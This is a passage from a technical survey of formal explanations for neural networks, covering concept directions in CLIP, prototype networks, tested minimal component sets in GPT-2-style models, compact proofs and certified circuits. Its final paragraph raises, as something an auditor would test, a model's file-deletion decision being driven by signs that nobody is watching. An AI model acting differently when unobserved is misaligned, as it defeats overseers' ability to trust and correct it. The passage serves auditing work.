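Some explanations are odd, however. When CLIP correctly recognised annual crops in satellite images, "fairy" and "coal" were each among the five explanations that applied to the most images. The classifier may be relying on something irrelevant, or the direction labelled "fairy" may represent something else, such as a texture. Canizales and colleagues similarly suggest that the linear map could be why VGG19's explanations were the least plausible. One erasure method often changed VGG19's decision even when it erased nothing,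 because it first rebuilds the vector from a few concepts and loses the rest of the vector's information.

### Prototypes

Some image classifiers have their concepts built in. A prototype network, for example, compares its internal representations of an image's patches with stored ones from training images, called prototypes. It gives each prototype an activation, which in most designs is its similarity to the best-matching patch, and a linear layer turns the activations into class scores. An abductive latent explanation is a set of these activations or similarities that guarantees the predicted class. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from networks that use Euclidean distance to several other kinds of prototype network.

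Their simplest method reports activations from largest to smallest until the class is certain. Suppose class A has two prototypes, with activations 9 and 7, class B has three, and each class's score is the sum of its own activations. Reporting 9 and 7 fixes A's score at 16, but each of B's prototypes could still be as high as 7, for a total of 21. If the next activation is 4 and belongs to B, none of B's prototypes can exceed 4, so B scores at most 12 and the three reported activations guarantee class A.

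Other methods use geometry, so that each reported distance limits many unreported ones. For example, if a patch is at distance 2 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 10 from a second, the patch must be between 8 and 12 from the second. None of these methods requires a verifier, and the guarantee holds for every image with the reported values, whatever the encoder computes, as with the exact explanations of linear probes.

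The guaranteed explanations are much longer than the ones such networks usually display. The designers of ProtoPNet, the original prototype network, recommended showing as many prototypes as one class has, which is about ten in the version trained on 102 kinds of flower. Guaranteeing the class took 199 prototypes on average, which were found in a third of a second. The distance-based method needed 5,273 patch-prototype pairs and took a minute.

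PIP-Net, a design in which each class depends on few prototypes, did much better, averaging 18 on photographs of birds. On the same photographs, the geometric methods ran out of time for two of the five designs. Soria and colleagues conclude that networks with sparse final layers are better suited to formal explanation. An auditor can't apply this approach to an ordinary language model, which has no prototypes.

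### Small sets in transformers, tested but not proved

The evidence that a few components can be enough to determine a language model's prediction comes from experiments. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and counted 46,080 components. Most are units in the layers that follow attention, and the rest are single channels of attention heads. For a given prediction, a program searches for a small set of components that reproduces it. To test a set, the program zeroes all other components at that position, recomputes the chosen ones, and checks whether the model still predicts the same token.

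The search succeeded on 115 of 150 predictions, and the sets it found had a median of eight components. Eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight with the largest contributions did so in 7% of cases. Oskin had excluded another 12% of the predictions because the model gave the same token with every component at that position set to zero. In twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the typical set had two to sixteen components, and the largest models were at the low end of that range.

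These numbers are far lower than the thousands of components in many published circuits. But the search stops once removing any single member would keep the set from working. This guarantees only local minimality, so smaller working sets may exist. When the program started from a different place, it often found a different set, and in a fifth of cases the two sets had no members in common. The sets also apply to only one position, since the model processes the rest of the text normally.

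Above all, the test uses only one value for each outside component, and zero makes the test easier to pass because it also removes the contributions that oppose the prediction. In Oskin's model, the contributions against the predicted token typically add up to twenty times the net contribution in its favour. Suppose the components in favour contribute 210 and those against contribute 200, for a net of 10. With everything else at zero, a single component that contributes 5 is enough to pass the test.

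A proof would have to cover less favourable values. If each outside component may take any value between zero and its actual one, then in the worst case all the opposition is present and no support comes from outside the set. The set must then supply more than 200 of the 210, or about 95% of the support. By Oskin's count, even 90% of the support requires about 12,000 components. This estimate is rough because it ignores how components affect one another, but it suggests a provably sufficient set could be a thousand times larger than a tested one.

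Oskin tried one other background, which replaces the outside components with what they would deliver if they only carried information from layer to layer. The median set had 18 components, compared with 16 when the same search used zeros. This small difference is reassuring about the choice of zero, but a proof would cover far more than two backgrounds.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Compact proofs instead use an account of the mechanism to prove something about performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to return the largest of several numbers. Running such a model on every input also proves its accuracy, but that proof is very long. Someone who knows how the model works can shorten the proof by treating many inputs together. If the account of the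 mechanism is wrong or incomplete, the proven accuracy comes out low. The length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees therefore measure how good the explanation is. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Such a proof covers performance over all inputs, so it is closer than a theorem about one decision to what a developer wants to claim before a release. But people have to work out the mechanism first, and Gross and colleagues found that the small errors an explanation doesn't account for add up, which makes the approach hard to extend to larger models.

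### What a proof about components adds

Certified circuits can distinguish networks that have identical sufficient reasons. For example, both versions of the code reviewer approve the file "F – – T –". In the overriding network, the layer that discards the signal for F, together with whatever drives that layer, is enough for approval, so the circuit can leave out the unit for F. In the blinded network, the reviewer would flag the file if the unit for F became active, so a sufficient circuit must include that unit. An auditor who saw both circuits would know which network has a layer worth removing.

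Proving that one circuit is faithful doesn't rule out other faithful circuits, though. In the XOR network, v₁ is a faithful circuit, and so is the pair v₂ and v₄. An auditor who received only the second circuit would think that the network computes its output through x₁.

For a language model, patching robustness has an advantage over token-based explanations. The prompt stays fixed, and an auditor can state a range for each component directly, for example from recordings on other texts, so the number of possible prompts no longer matters. But the ranges still widen from layer to layer, and attention still loosens them. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to handle more models as verifiers do, and they list transformers among the architectures that remain a major challenge.

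A larger verifier also wouldn't establish what a component means. It could prove that three units in a language model are sufficient for its decision to delete a file, but the auditor would still have to find out whether those units respond to the user's instructions or to signs that nobody is watching. That takes experiments that change the instructions in some inputs and the signs of oversight in others.
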